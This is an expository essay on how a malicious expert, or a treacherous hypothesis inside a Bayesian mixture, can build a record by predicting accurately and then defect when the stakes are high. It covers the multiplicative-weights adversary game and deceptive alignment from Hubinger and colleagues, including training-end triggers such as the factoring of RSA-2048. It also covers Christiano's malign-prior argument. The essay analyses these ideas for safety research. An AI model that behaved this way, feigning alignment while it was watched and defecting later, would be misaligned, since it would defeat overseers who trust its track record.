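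Su and colleagues trace the effect to the first token of the text. The router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores on that token but spreads its scores more evenly on most others. The super experts then add huge values to the network's internal representation of the first token. In later layers, these values make the attention mechanism, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, put much of its weight on the first token. Attention heads seem to use this token as a place to put weight that isn't needed elsewhere. Without the super experts, the first token receives about 90% less attention, and the weight moves to tokens where it matters.

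A large output isn't enough to make an expert important, though. Three experts in the last layer of Qwen3 also produce extreme values, but skipping them raised the model's perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. Skipping the super experts raised it to 59.86.

Each text has only one first token, so a super expert can receive a very small share of the total routing and still be essential to the model. Su and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both studied Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its three super experts are in the first four layers, but none of them appears in those layers' standing committees. In DeepSeek-R1, five of the ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token without the router selecting them.

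A component can also be essential without having control, which requires the output to follow that component whatever the others produce. These models process text from left to right, so nothing later in the text can affect how they process the first token. A super expert therefore adds the same thing to that token whether the rest of the text is a mathematics problem or a recipe. Removing the expert can ruin the answer, but its contribution to the first token can't steer the model towards one answer to a question over another.

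## A malicious expert against multiplicative weights

A malicious component can choose when to be wrong. Truong and Kiyavash (2013), in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice*, modeled this as a game between one malicious expert and a forecaster that weights its experts by their records. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, give as possible examples people who submit false ratings to a film recommendation site and a compromised sensor that sends false signals to a network.

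### The rules of the game

Two experts predict a yes-or-no outcome in each round. The honest expert is right with probability μ, independently in each round. The malicious expert knows μ and sees the outcome before it predicts. It can tell the truth or lie, and it aims to maximize the forecaster's total loss. The forecaster predicts the weighted average of the two predictions, incurs absolute loss, and uses a fixed penalty factor β. It does not know that either expert is malicious.

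If *w* is the malicious expert's weight, each round has four possible results.

| Malicious expert | Honest expert | Forecaster's loss | Malicious expert's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | Right | *w* | Fall by η |
| Lies | Wrong | 1 | No change |
| Tells the truth | Right | 0 | No change |
| Tells the truth | Wrong | 1 − *w* | Rise by η |

A lie by the malicious expert adds exactly *w* more to the forecaster's loss in that round than the truth would, whatever the honest expert predicts. The weights change only when the experts disagree.

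The examples below use μ = 0.8 and β = 1/e, so η is 1. A lie then lowers the malicious expert's log-odds by 1 with probability 0.8, and a true prediction raises them by 1 with probability 0.2. On average, four truthful rounds offset one lie.

To find the best policy, let V(*n*, *w*) be the highest expected total loss that the malicious expert can cause in *n* remaining rounds. Write *w*↓ and *w*↑ for its weight after the log-odds fall or rise by η. Then V(0, *w*) = 0, and V(*n* + 1, *w*) is the larger of

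lie: 1 − μ + μ*w* + μV(*n*, *w*↓) + (1 − μ)V(*n*, *w*)

truth: (1 − μ)(1 − *w*) + (1 − μ)V(*n*, *w*↑) + μV(*n*, *w*)

This is a dynamic programme, solved backwards from the last round. In that round the malicious expert always lies, because its weight has no further use. Suppose one lie has already reduced its weight from 0.5 to 0.27. With four rounds left, lying again gives an expected total loss of 1.231, slightly more than the 1.224 from telling the truth. With five rounds left, telling the truth is better, at 1.466 against 1.455, because enough rounds remain to use the weight it might regain.

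The number of possible histories at least doubles with each round, but the weight depends only on how many steps up and down the expert has taken. After *k* rounds, the weight can take at most 2*k* + 1 values. Etesami and colleagues use this to compute the best policy in time that grows no faster than the cube of the number of rounds.

It is a strong assumption that the malicious expert knows the outcomes. Etesami and colleagues find that a malicious expert with no information about the outcomes can do no better than guess at random. The journal version of the paper (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2021) describes one that knows only some outcomes. In the other rounds it copies the honest expert, which leaves the weights unchanged, so it loses no influence while it waits for a round whose outcome it knows.

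### When lying every time is the best policy

The malicious expert's best policy depends on how we measure the forecaster's loss. Truong and Kiyavash proved that under logarithmic loss, the expert should lie in every round. Etesami and colleagues explain that the immediate harm from a lie then far outweighs the lost credibility. When the experts make yes-or-no predictions and both are wrong, the forecaster has given the actual outcome a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. The first lie has a one in five chance of causing this.

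Absolute loss can't exceed 1 in a round, so a malicious expert can benefit from protecting a good record. If it also values harm now more than the same harm later, its best policy in the two-expert game is to tell the truth until its weight reaches a threshold and then lie. If lying brings its weight back below the threshold, it returns to telling the truth. This is the simplest form of strategic dominance. Nobody has to program the honest phase separately, because it follows from the aim of causing as much loss as possible.

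### Plans fixed in advance

Now suppose there is no discounting, but the malicious expert must choose all its predictions before the first round. Etesami and colleagues prove that always lying is nearly optimal here too. Over *N* rounds, the best plan causes at most 1 + O(√(ln *N*/*N*)) times as much expected loss as always lying, and this ratio approaches 1 as *N* grows.

They conclude that multiplicative weights isn't very robust, since a naive liar does almost as much damage as a sophisticated one. But neither does much damage. A constant liar starting with half the weight soon loses it, and its lies add only about 0.96 to the forecaster's expected loss, however long the game lasts. The rest of the loss, 0.2 per round, comes from the honest expert's errors. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang instead conclude from the same theorem that such an expert can't cause extra losses in the long run.

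Some plans do a little better than constant lying. Etesami and colleagues propose one that, with μ = 0.8, alternates one lie with four truths for half the game, then lies until the end. In their simulations, it caused more loss than constant lying in long games. In games of 10 to 26 rounds, it came close to the best possible plan and sometimes matched it.

A fixed plan can't respond to the honest expert's luck. If the malicious expert keeps repeating one lie and four truths, its log-odds after 1,000 rounds are on average back where they started, but in a typical run they are about 13 above or below that. When they are far below, the forecaster ignores the malicious expert's lies, and when they are far above, the malicious expert has control but still tells the truth in four rounds out of five.

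### A liar that adapts

An adaptive malicious expert sees the results of each round before choosing its next prediction. Bayraktar and colleagues study a two-state policy of this kind. Starting from equal weights, the malicious expert lies until a lie lowers its weight from 0.5 to 0.27. It then tells the truth until the honest expert errs, which restores its weight to 0.5, and starts lying again.

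We can calculate the average loss from one full cycle:

- The lying phase lasts 1.25 rounds on average. The last of these adds a loss of 0.5. Before it, there is an average of 0.25 rounds in which both experts are wrong, each with a loss of 1.
- The truthful phase lasts five rounds on average. The forecaster loses nothing until the honest expert errs, and then it loses 0.73.

The total is 1.48 over 6.25 rounds, or about 0.237 per round. The general formula is

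average loss = 1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(*w* − *w*↓)

where *w* is the weight at which the expert lies.

Following the honest expert alone would give an average loss of 0.20. The malicious expert also lies in exactly 20% of rounds under this policy, so the two experts have the same long-run accuracy. The additional loss of 0.037 comes entirely from timing, because the malicious expert lies when its weight is 0.5 and tells the truth when its weight is 0.27. An operator who compared only their error rates couldn't tell which expert was malicious.

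Bayraktar and colleagues also prove an upper bound of 1 − μ² on the long-run loss per round, which is 0.36 here. They obtain it by rescaling the dynamic programme into a differential equation and solving it. The bound corresponds to an ideal case for the malicious expert, in which it has all the weight in the rounds when it lies and none in the others. It can lie in at most a fifth of rounds without steadily losing weight, so the forecaster would lose 1 in a fifth of rounds and an average of 0.2 in the rest, for an overall average of 0.36.

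With β = 1/e, the malicious expert can't get close to that, because its weight can't jump from nearly zero to nearly one. A longer honest phase doesn't help either. Suppose it climbs *m* steps by telling the truth and then lies its way back down. Each step up costs the forecaster 1 minus the weight before the step, and each step down costs 0.25 plus the weight before the step. When we add these up, the weights in between cancel, leaving

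average loss = 0.20 + (top weight − bottom weight) ÷ (6.25*m*)

The top and bottom weights differ by less than 1, so a campaign of ten steps adds less than 0.016 per round. A single step near equal weights adds the most. If a policy keeps the weight from rising or falling forever, each step up is paired with a later step down between the same two weights, so no such policy can have a higher long-run average than the best single step. Starting from equal weights, the maximum long-run average is therefore 0.237 for these values of μ and β, and the adaptive liar can raise the forecaster's long-run average loss by less than a fifth.

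Simulations by Etesami and colleagues are consistent with this. The best adaptive policy always caused more loss than the best fixed plan, and the gap widened as games got longer. Other simulations replaced the single honest expert with four, keeping the malicious expert's starting weight at 0.2. When all four were right half the time, the results were almost the same as with one honest expert of that accuracy and the same combined weight. The results matched less closely when the four experts' accuracies ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 but still averaged 0.5, probably because the forecaster shifts weight to the best honest expert, which makes the honest side more accurate as the game goes on.

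Several malicious experts can also coordinate their answers. Aggarwal, Castellanos Joo and Gupta (2017), in *Beating the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, simulated a weighted vote among 1,000 experts. An adversary controlled 100 of them, and the rest guessed at random. In each round, the adversary tried to make the vote wrong while having as many of its highest-weighted experts as possible tell the truth. The combined weight of the adversary's experts rose at first, then began to fall after about 11 rounds as the luckier honest experts built up good records. Honest experts who did better than chance would probably have overtaken them sooner.

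### Why a falling learning rate helps

The adaptive liar benefits from the difference between its weight before and after a lie. A smaller learning rate reduces that difference. The table gives the formula's results for other fixed rates, again with μ = 0.8 and equal starting weights.

| η | Highest long-run loss per round |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.237 |
| 2 | 0.261 |
| Very large | 0.280 |

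With any fixed rate, some extra loss remains in every round. Bayraktar and colleagues therefore let the rate fall, setting η to √(8 ln 2/*t*) in round *t*. Their proof uses the regret bound for a falling rate, which holds for every sequence of predictions and so covers an expert that adapts. Over *N* rounds, the forecaster's expected loss is at most

(1 − μ)*N* + √(2*N* ln 2) + √((ln 2)/8)

The first term is the honest expert's expected loss. The second grows only with the square root of *N*, so its contribution to the average loss approaches zero as *N* grows, and the limit is at most 1 − μ. The malicious expert can always reach 1 − μ by lying in every round, so the limit is exactly 1 − μ, or 0.20 in the example.

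| Rounds | Extra loss from the two-state policy at η = 1 | Limit on extra loss with a falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 370 | 118 |
| 1,000,000 | 37,000 | 1,178 |

The forecaster must apply the current learning rate to each expert's whole record, as in the schedule that Mourtada and Gaïffas study. The theorem behind the proof assumes this, but in the update that Bayraktar and colleagues give, each loss keeps the learning rate of the round in which it occurred. Early rounds then count for more than later ones, and a malicious expert can exploit this by telling the truth at first.

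For example, if the malicious expert tells the truth for 10,000 rounds and then lies constantly, it keeps its majority for about 5,600 more rounds under the update as written. The forecaster is wrong in nearly all of those, so its average loss over the whole period is about 0.36. The defence works only if the forecaster applies the current rate to the whole record, in which case the majority lasts for about 2,500 rounds and the average loss is 0.20.

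### When some rounds matter more

The game counts all errors equally, so the timing of the malicious expert's lies matters only through the expert's weight. If the stakes vary, the expert can save its lies for the rounds where they do the most harm.

Suppose the rate is again fixed at η = 1 and the malicious expert tells the truth for 50 rounds. The honest expert errs about ten times, so the malicious expert's log-odds rise to about 10, which gives it odds of about 22,000 to 1 (e^10). If it lies in round 51, the forecaster follows it almost completely. The lie lowers its odds by at most a factor of e, to no lower than about 8,100 to 1, which still gives it a weight of about 0.9999. The malicious expert therefore keeps control, and it will recover this loss after about five more truthful rounds.

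The forecaster's total loss over the 51 rounds is about 2, half of it from the early rounds before the malicious expert took over. The honest expert alone would have made about ten errors, so the malicious expert greatly improved the ensemble's average loss. But if round 51 mattered a thousand times more than each of the others, the ensemble's total harm would be about 1,001. The honest expert's expected harm would be about 210, because it had only a 20% chance of getting round 51 wrong.

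This can continue indefinitely. If one round in a hundred has high stakes, the malicious expert can lie in every high-stakes round and still gain about 19 in log-odds per hundred rounds, because it errs once while the honest expert errs about 20 times. Its weight would fall relative to the honest expert's only if it lied in more than 20% of all rounds, and high-stakes events are usually much rarer than that.

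A falling learning rate doesn't solve this problem. It ensures that the forecaster does nearly as well as the best expert, but the malicious expert is the best expert when every error counts the same. The forecaster could instead multiply each recorded loss by the stakes of the round, if it knew them. A lie in a round with a thousand times the usual stakes would then end the malicious expert's influence, but only after it had done harm. Preventing that harm requires limiting the expert's influence before the round begins.

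### How long to wait

Military strategists face a similar choice when they have a double agent or have broken an enemy code. Using this advantage to surprise the enemy may reveal it, so they must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) gives a general model of this decision, and *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts it to undiscovered flaws in an opponent's software.

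In their model, the attacker knows the current stakes but only the probability distribution of future ones. The resource remains usable for another period with probability *S* if the attacker uses it and *P* if the attacker doesn't. The attacker also discounts the future by a factor *d* per period. The best policy is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach some threshold. If *q* is the probability that they do, and *G* is the average stakes when they do, then

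value of the resource = *qG* ÷ (1 − *dP* + *qd*(*P* − *S*))

The attacker chooses the threshold that maximizes this value. If the stakes never change, the attacker should use the resource immediately and for as long as possible. The more the stakes are concentrated in rare events, the longer the attacker should wait.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate such uneven stakes with a die whose faces are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The table shows the results of their formula for this die with *d* = 0.9 and *P* = 1 (an unused resource never expires).

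| Chance that the resource survives a use | Best policy | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Use it in every period | 105 |
| 50% | Wait for 16 or 32 | 32 |
| 0% | Wait for 32 | 21 |

An expert with a long record under multiplicative weights is close to the first row, because it keeps control after almost any single lie. A forecaster that permanently removed an expert after one lie would move this expert to the last row. That would reduce the total harm by 80%, but the one remaining lie would come when the stakes were highest. The forecaster would also have to distinguish lies from honest errors, or it would soon remove the honest expert too.

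A malicious expert's weight grows while it waits, unlike a software flaw, which can only become less useful to a waiting attacker because someone may find and fix it. Axelrod suggests that better observation may increase the potential for deception. Similarly, each additional scored round in the expert game gives the malicious expert another chance to build up its record before it lies.

### A receiver who expects deception

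A multiplicative-weights forecaster adjusts an expert's weight according to its accuracy, regardless of why the expert was accurate. Economists have studied receivers who consider those reasons. In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Only actions can show reliability, so people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. The theory also describes when someone benefits from exploiting that reputation. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), in models of this kind the sender typically builds trust early, then exploits it and so destroys it.

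*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a small example based on related models. In each of five periods, a board fills a post with either a safe candidate or a more efficient one. The safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. The efficient candidate is worth 1 if they follow the board's preferred policy and 0 if they don't. The board believes the efficient candidate has a one in three chance of sharing its preferences. Otherwise the candidate is hostile and prefers the other policy, but also values holding the post.

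With only one period, the board would choose the safe candidate, because the efficient one would be worth only a third on average. With five periods, Salonen and Wiberg find an equilibrium in which the board appoints the efficient candidate for the first four. A hostile candidate follows the board's policy for three periods, does so with probability one half in the fourth, and follows its own policy in the fifth. By letting a possibly hostile candidate build a reputation, the board gets an expected total of about 4.17, compared with 2.5 from always choosing the safe candidate.

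The board's belief that the candidate is friendly stays at one third for the first three periods, because both types would behave well then and good behaviour isn't evidence for either. Good behaviour in the fourth period, when a hostile candidate might have defected, raises the belief to one half. If the candidate defects, the belief falls to zero.

Unlike the board in the example, a multiplicative-weights forecaster gives full credit for a correct prediction even if a malicious expert would have had good reason to tell the truth in that round, and it treats a lie like an honest mistake. The board knows what a hostile candidate wants and how many periods remain. A forecaster usually has neither piece of information, so it can't identify which accurate predictions are weak evidence of good intent.

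Recent models come closer to the forecaster's situation. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) studies a sender who manages a public credibility score that follows a mechanical rule, rather than the beliefs of a rational receiver. *The Confidence Game* (2026), on people who delegate decisions to AI systems, treats the sender's honesty and ability separately. A weight based on past errors combines the two into one number, so a highly able but dishonest expert can have a higher weight than an honest expert of moderate ability.

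Rewarding a good reputation can also distort the advice of experts who mean well. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser has the same preferences as the decision-maker but worries about seeming biased. If the truth is what a biased adviser would say, the unbiased one has a reason to lie to keep some influence over later decisions. If the adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

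## A hypothesis that predicts well in order to be kept

A malicious expert is outside the forecaster, but a Bayesian mixture could face a similar problem from one of its own hypotheses. If any computer program can serve as a hypothesis, some will contain planners. Such a program could work out which prediction would best serve some aim, and that predicting accurately until then would preserve its weight.

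A treacherous hypothesis predicts as well as the true one until it defects, which means making a wrong prediction that serves some other end. It has one disadvantage compared with the malicious expert, which gained weight whenever it predicted correctly and the honest expert erred. No hypothesis can be expected to gain weight relative to the true one. A treacherous hypothesis can at best keep its relative weight from falling, so its starting weight matters a lot.

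### Why more data doesn't help

As in any Bayesian mixture, the ratio between the two posteriors stays constant while the predictions match. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives

posterior of treacherous ÷ posterior of true

= (prior of treacherous ÷ prior of true) × (P(data) under treacherous ÷ P(data) under true)

The probability of the data under a hypothesis is the product of the probabilities it gave to each successive outcome. If two hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, their products are equal and the ratio between them is 1, however many observations there have been.

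Suppose the true hypothesis has a prior of 2^−100 and a treacherous one has 2^−110. The odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the true one, and they stay the same while the data eliminate the hypotheses that predict badly. Once only these two remain, the true one has 99.9% of the weight and the treacherous one has 0.1%. Both weights have grown by the same factor, about 10^30.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same step in a proof. For any program in the mixture, it builds a variant that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, then switches to a different policy. If the variant needs ten more bits of code and each bit halves the prior, it has 1/1,024 of the original's weight until the event occurs. More data rule out triggers that have already happened. But the paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still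 to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so a fairly simple trigger is almost always available.

Even a share of 1/1,024 can matter if something else amplifies it. Cohen and colleagues study an agent that seeks reward but is penalised for departing from the mixture's predictions. If a policy has that share of the mixture, the total penalty for following it is at most ten bits, however long the agent does so. In their experiment with a language model, an agent exploited simple behaviours that the predictor did not readily rule out, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

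### One defection or a million

Suppose the true hypothesis is always certain and always right, and every other harmless hypothesis is gone. If the treacherous hypothesis now gives the actual outcome a probability of zero, the weighted average still gives that outcome 99.9%, and a vote still picks it. The treacherous hypothesis then loses all its weight. Only a system that sampled one hypothesis at random could go wrong, with a probability of 1 in 1,025.

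With the priors reversed, the treacherous hypothesis has 99.9% of the weight and controls every vote. When it makes its false prediction, the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.1%. The true hypothesis takes over in the next round, which is too late if the decision was irreversible.

In another case, the true hypothesis again has a prior of 2^−100, but there are also about a million (2^20) treacherous hypotheses with priors of 2^−110 each, which differ only in when they defect. Together they outweigh the true one by 1,024 to 1. If they all defect in the same round, the result is the same as with the priors reversed. If each defects in a different round, the others agree with the true hypothesis every time, and no defector ever has more than 0.1% of the weight.

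| Case | Most weight behind a wrong prediction | Wrong votes | Total excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One treacherous hypothesis, behind by 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.001 |
| One treacherous hypothesis, ahead by 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 1 | 6.9 |
| A million, defecting together | 99.9% | 1 | 6.9 |
| A million, defecting one at a time | 0.1% | 0 | 6.9 |

The last two rows have the same total loss, but in one it all occurs in a single round, and in the other it is spread across rounds in amounts too small to change any vote.

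A million treacherous hypotheses may also be less of a threat than they sound. Specifying one arbitrary round out of a million takes about 20 bits. Under a prior that penalises length, a million hypotheses that each specify a different round would therefore have roughly the same combined weight as a single hypothesis that doesn't need to specify one.

The ln(1/prior) limit on the mixture's excess loss allows all four cases. For a prior of 2^−100, the limit is 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats over the whole run. A vote can go wrong only if the mixture gives the actual outcome a probability of one half or less, which adds at least 0.69 nats to its loss, so the limit allows 100 wrong votes. These could all come in the first hour, or after ten years of correct votes, in the week when errors matter most.

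The limit also applies from any later round onward, with the true hypothesis's current weight in place of its prior. The limit is then 0.001 nats in the first case, too little for even one wrong vote, and 6.9 nats in the others, enough for ten wrong votes. But the hypotheses have made the same predictions so far, so an operator can't tell from the record which case applies.

### Defecting a little at a time

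A hypothesis that makes probabilistic predictions can defect without losing all its weight. Suppose the true hypothesis gives some event a 1% chance and the treacherous one gives it 99%. The event probably doesn't happen, and the treacherous hypothesis's odds against the true one then fall by a factor of 99. If it was ahead by 1,024 to 1, it is still ahead by about 10 to 1, so it keeps control and can defect once more.

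The treacherous hypothesis loses its lead even more slowly if it shifts its predictions by less. If the true probability is 50% and it assigns 51%, it loses an average of 0.0002 nats per round, and a lead of 1,024 to 1 lasts for about 35,000 rounds. If it assigns 60%, it loses 0.020 nats per round and the lead lasts for about 340. The loss per round grows with the square of the shift, while the effect on the output grows only in proportion to it. If the system samples its outputs from the mixture, the one-point shift produces about 350 extra outputs of the favoured kind before the lead runs out, compared with about 34 for the ten-point shift.

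### What the argument needs

The constant ratio is just arithmetic. Whether it is dangerous depends on three further claims:

- The mixture contains treacherous hypotheses.
- They are not much more complex than the true one.
- They can tell when a wrong prediction pays.

Unlike a mixture of possible coin biases, a mixture of all computable programs contains treacherous hypotheses, such as the variants that Cohen and colleagues construct. Those variants don't need to have aims, and where programs with aims might come from is a separate question.

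The claim about complexity is the most sensitive to small errors, because each bit doubles or halves the odds. If the true hypothesis takes a billion bits to describe, a gap of ten bits is 0.000001% of its length but changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A gap of 100 bits would make the odds about 10^30 to 1 in one direction or the other.

Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that nobody knows how to guarantee that treacherous hypotheses are longer than benign ones. They seem likely to be longer, since they have to predict the world and also represent a goal, make plans and choose a moment to defect. But if the world contains agents with goals, an accurate hypothesis already has to describe planning, and a treacherous one could reuse that description. It may also be possible to make any hypothesis treacherous by inserting a short piece of code.

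The inserted code would only produce a treacherous hypothesis that ranks just below the original. This is the case in the first row of the table, which is harmless unless many hypotheses defect together. To rank above the original, the treacherous hypothesis would need a shorter way to make the same predictions. Michael Cohen, replying to the prospectus, thinks that simply choosing the most probable hypothesis probably solves the problem in theory, but he still wants protection in case he is wrong.

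Another idea is to penalise slow programs. The speed prior, a standard way to do this, treats each doubling of running time as one more bit of length. A program that ran a thousand times as long to look for opportunities would therefore lose only about ten bits. Demski also considers harsher penalties, but points out that a treacherous program could spread the necessary computation over many rounds. He concludes that there is not yet a strong reason to think a time penalty helps.

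### Knowing when to defect

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, analyse the equivalent problem for a single trained network. They use the term mesa-optimizer for a learned model that itself searches for outputs that score well on some objective. In what they call deceptive alignment, the model pursues the training objective only because doing so protects a different objective of its own. They propose three necessary conditions:

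1. The model's objective extends across the updates that training makes to it.
2. The model can represent the fact that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
3. The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

In one toy example, training rewards an agent for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the agent wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes and three afterwards. If the agent goes to B during training, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and reaches B in all three later ones. Even an agent that couldn't tell training episodes from later ones would do best to choose at random, going to B with a fixed probability somewhat above one half.

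Bayesian updating changes a hypothesis's weight but never the hypothesis itself, so the conditions have to be adapted. A treacherous hypothesis needs an aim that its later predictions can serve, a model of how accuracy affects its weight, and some way to recognise when giving up weight to pursue that aim is worth more than keeping it. If defecting once would lose it all its weight, it should wait for the highest stakes, like Axelrod and Iliev's attacker with a resource that works only once.

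Hubinger and colleagues think a model could learn about its situation from its inputs. For example, a system that forecasts technology stocks might receive data on current AI methods. They also list signs that training is over, such as someone publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor during training. On a complex task, looking for such signs could require little extra computation. They call their analysis speculative.

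### Intent and late failure

A hypothesis can fail late without any intent to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door was red. It may have learned to seek red things instead, in which case it would go to the wrong objects in a maze with blue doors. The agent never concealed anything, because the two goals led to the same behaviour in training. Demski deliberately uses "treacherous turn" for any competent pursuit of unwanted goals that begins after deployment, whether or not the system intended to deceive anyone.

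The constant-ratio argument covers both kinds of hypothesis, since Bayes' rule uses only their predictions. The two kinds differ in when their errors come. Suppose one round in a hundred matters a thousand times as much as each of the others. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of harm, a hypothesis that fails in one random round does about 11 on average, while one that chooses to fail in a round that matters does 1,000. Demski argues that we can trust a prior to predict well and still not trust it for making decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic if something selects them adversarially.

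The remedies also differ, because testing with doors of many colours would probably expose the agent that seeks red but might not expose a hypothesis that could recognise a test.

### Whether the fault lies in the hypothesis

In a comment on the prospectus, John Wentworth objects that many supposed cases of treachery are mistakes in what we ask for. Suppose a model knows of a Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate people through the model's predictions, and we ask the model what he will do. He can influence us through the prediction if it carries information about his choice, and the prediction is useless if it doesn't. The model has no hidden flaw to remove, and it isn't clear what we would want it to do. Wentworth argues more generally that an objective has no meaning apart from the data and the prior. If we specified all three correctly, the best-scoring hypothesis would be safe, and the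 only remaining danger would be that the search might not find it.

Demski replies that a problem can belong to both categories, and that someone has to fix the prior whatever we call the fault. He adds that machine learning rarely has a fully specified objective, because developers want accuracy on future data they don't have. Another commenter doubts that anyone could specify the objective, data and prior precisely enough, since that would be much like specifying the result in advance. Wentworth accepts that a problem can belong to both categories, but still thinks we have to ask what we want first.

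The Dr Nefarious example shows a limit of the constant-ratio argument. The harm comes from an accurate prediction, so giving all the weight to the true hypothesis wouldn't prevent it. Another of Wentworth's examples breaks the assumption of equal predictions. An agent in the world produces a particular string of bits, and a hypothesis gains weight by predicting it perfectly. Ten such bits would multiply its odds by 1,024 against a harmless hypothesis that treated them as coin flips. The true hypothesis would also have predicted the string, but a realistic mixture may not contain the true hypothesis.

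A third commenter says that being unable to rule something out is no reason to worry about it unless there is a positive case that it will happen. Demski concedes that he oversold this point. His positive case is that a powerful search covers a space that includes treacherous models, and these would score well in training, so the search might find one.

Some researchers think the danger is small for particular kinds of system. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments for expecting systems trained to imitate humans to cause extinction, including the deceptive alignment argument. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training a predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior without rewarding it for the effects of its predictions. To be dangerous, the predictor would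 have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. They argue that such patterns are rare among untrained predictors and that training doesn't directly favour them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

Their proof covers harms that need many coordinated errors, so it may not cover a single well-timed defection. It also measures safety relative to the posterior that the predictor approximates. If a treacherous hypothesis had 99.9% of the weight in that posterior, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would reproduce the defection.

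## Whether the universal prior contains such hypotheses

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that under the best-known prior over all computer programs, some treacherous hypotheses would be shorter than the true one and so rank above it. Mark Xu expanded the argument in his 2020 essay *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Most of the debate since then has been in online essays and their comments. Demski's index, *Malign Prior Arguments* (2026), lists ten of these essays.

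### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior is a mixture of all programs, in which a program *n* bits long has a weight of 2^(−*n*). This is the probability of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. The prior probability of some data is then

P(data) = sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with the data

After the bits 0101, for example, the mixture predicts the next bit by comparing the total weight of the programs that print 01010 with the total weight of those that print 01011.

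The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. If that program has *N* bits, its prior is 2^(−*N*), so by Hutter's limit the mixture's total excess loss is at most *N* bits. This holds for any data that a program could generate.

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program will ever print another bit. *Learning Universal Predictors* calls this a significant barrier and mentions several approximations, including one that penalises slow programs.

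A program's length also depends on the programming language. Translating it into another language adds at most the length of an interpreter, a fixed number of bits, so the choice of language affects a predictor less as data accumulate. But it can permanently affect an agent that acts on its predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. AIXI may never explore enough to correct a bias in its prior, and the paper constructs a universal prior that can keep AIXI following a policy chosen in advance.

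### Christiano's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Short programs can run whole universes. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit into a few bytes, and the universal prior doesn't penalise long running times.
2. Some of these universes contain agents. If the physics is suitable, life may evolve and spread until it controls much of its universe.
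3. The agents can find out which predictions matter. They discover that their own world is simple, so it has a relatively large weight in the prior. They then work out where people in other worlds might use that prior to make important decisions.
4. The agents can output correct data and then deviate. They arrange the parts of their world that a program would most naturally read as output, so that these reproduce the data from one such place. At a crucial moment, they change the output to influence the decision.

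The variants that Cohen and colleagues construct are longer than the original program because they need extra code for the switch. Here the agents think of the switch themselves, so the program doesn't need that code.

Xu uses an analogy to show how the shortest way to produce an output can involve something with very different properties. Xu describes a version of the programming language Python in which every letter must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and use the command that runs quoted text as code. Any safety features of the new language would then be useless. In Christiano's argument, the agents' universe plays the role of that command.

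### Counting the bits

The true hypothesis has to describe our world and the place in it where the predictor's data come from, such as one particular camera. Let *L* be the total length of this description in bits. Specifying the location takes many bits because nothing in physics distinguishes this camera from countless other objects.

The agents can ignore most locations. Suppose that a fraction *s* of the prior's weight is on data that feed into important decisions. If the agents choose at random from those data alone, in proportion to their prior weights, our data are 1/*s* times as likely to come up. This saves

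*S* = log₂(1/*s*) bits

If *s* is one in a quadrillion, a figure Christiano has used as an example, *S* is about 50 bits. The program also has to specify a world with agents and a way of reading its output. Let *A* be the number of bits this takes, plus the bits needed to account for the chance that the agents adopt this plan.

| Hypothesis | Cost in bits |
|---|---|
| Our world, plus our place in it | *L* |
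| A simpler world, plus its agents' choice of us | *A* + *L* − *S* |

*L* appears in both rows, so the agents' hypothesis has the higher prior exactly when *A* is less than *S*. With *S* = 50, the odds would be 1,024 to 1 in its favor if *A* were 40 and 1,024 to 1 against it if *A* were 60. More data wouldn't change these odds until the agents deviated, because both hypotheses would make the same predictions until then.

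Xu guesses that a world with agents might take 16 bytes, or 128 bits, to specify, within a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 16 bytes consist of six for the rules of the Game of Life, eight for a starting pattern and two for a way of reading the output. He also estimates that between one in a million and one in a billion worlds use a version of the prior that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. Even if we add the 50 bits from Christiano's example and assume that the savings don't overlap, *S* is at most 90, and the agents' hypothesis loses by at least 38 bits.

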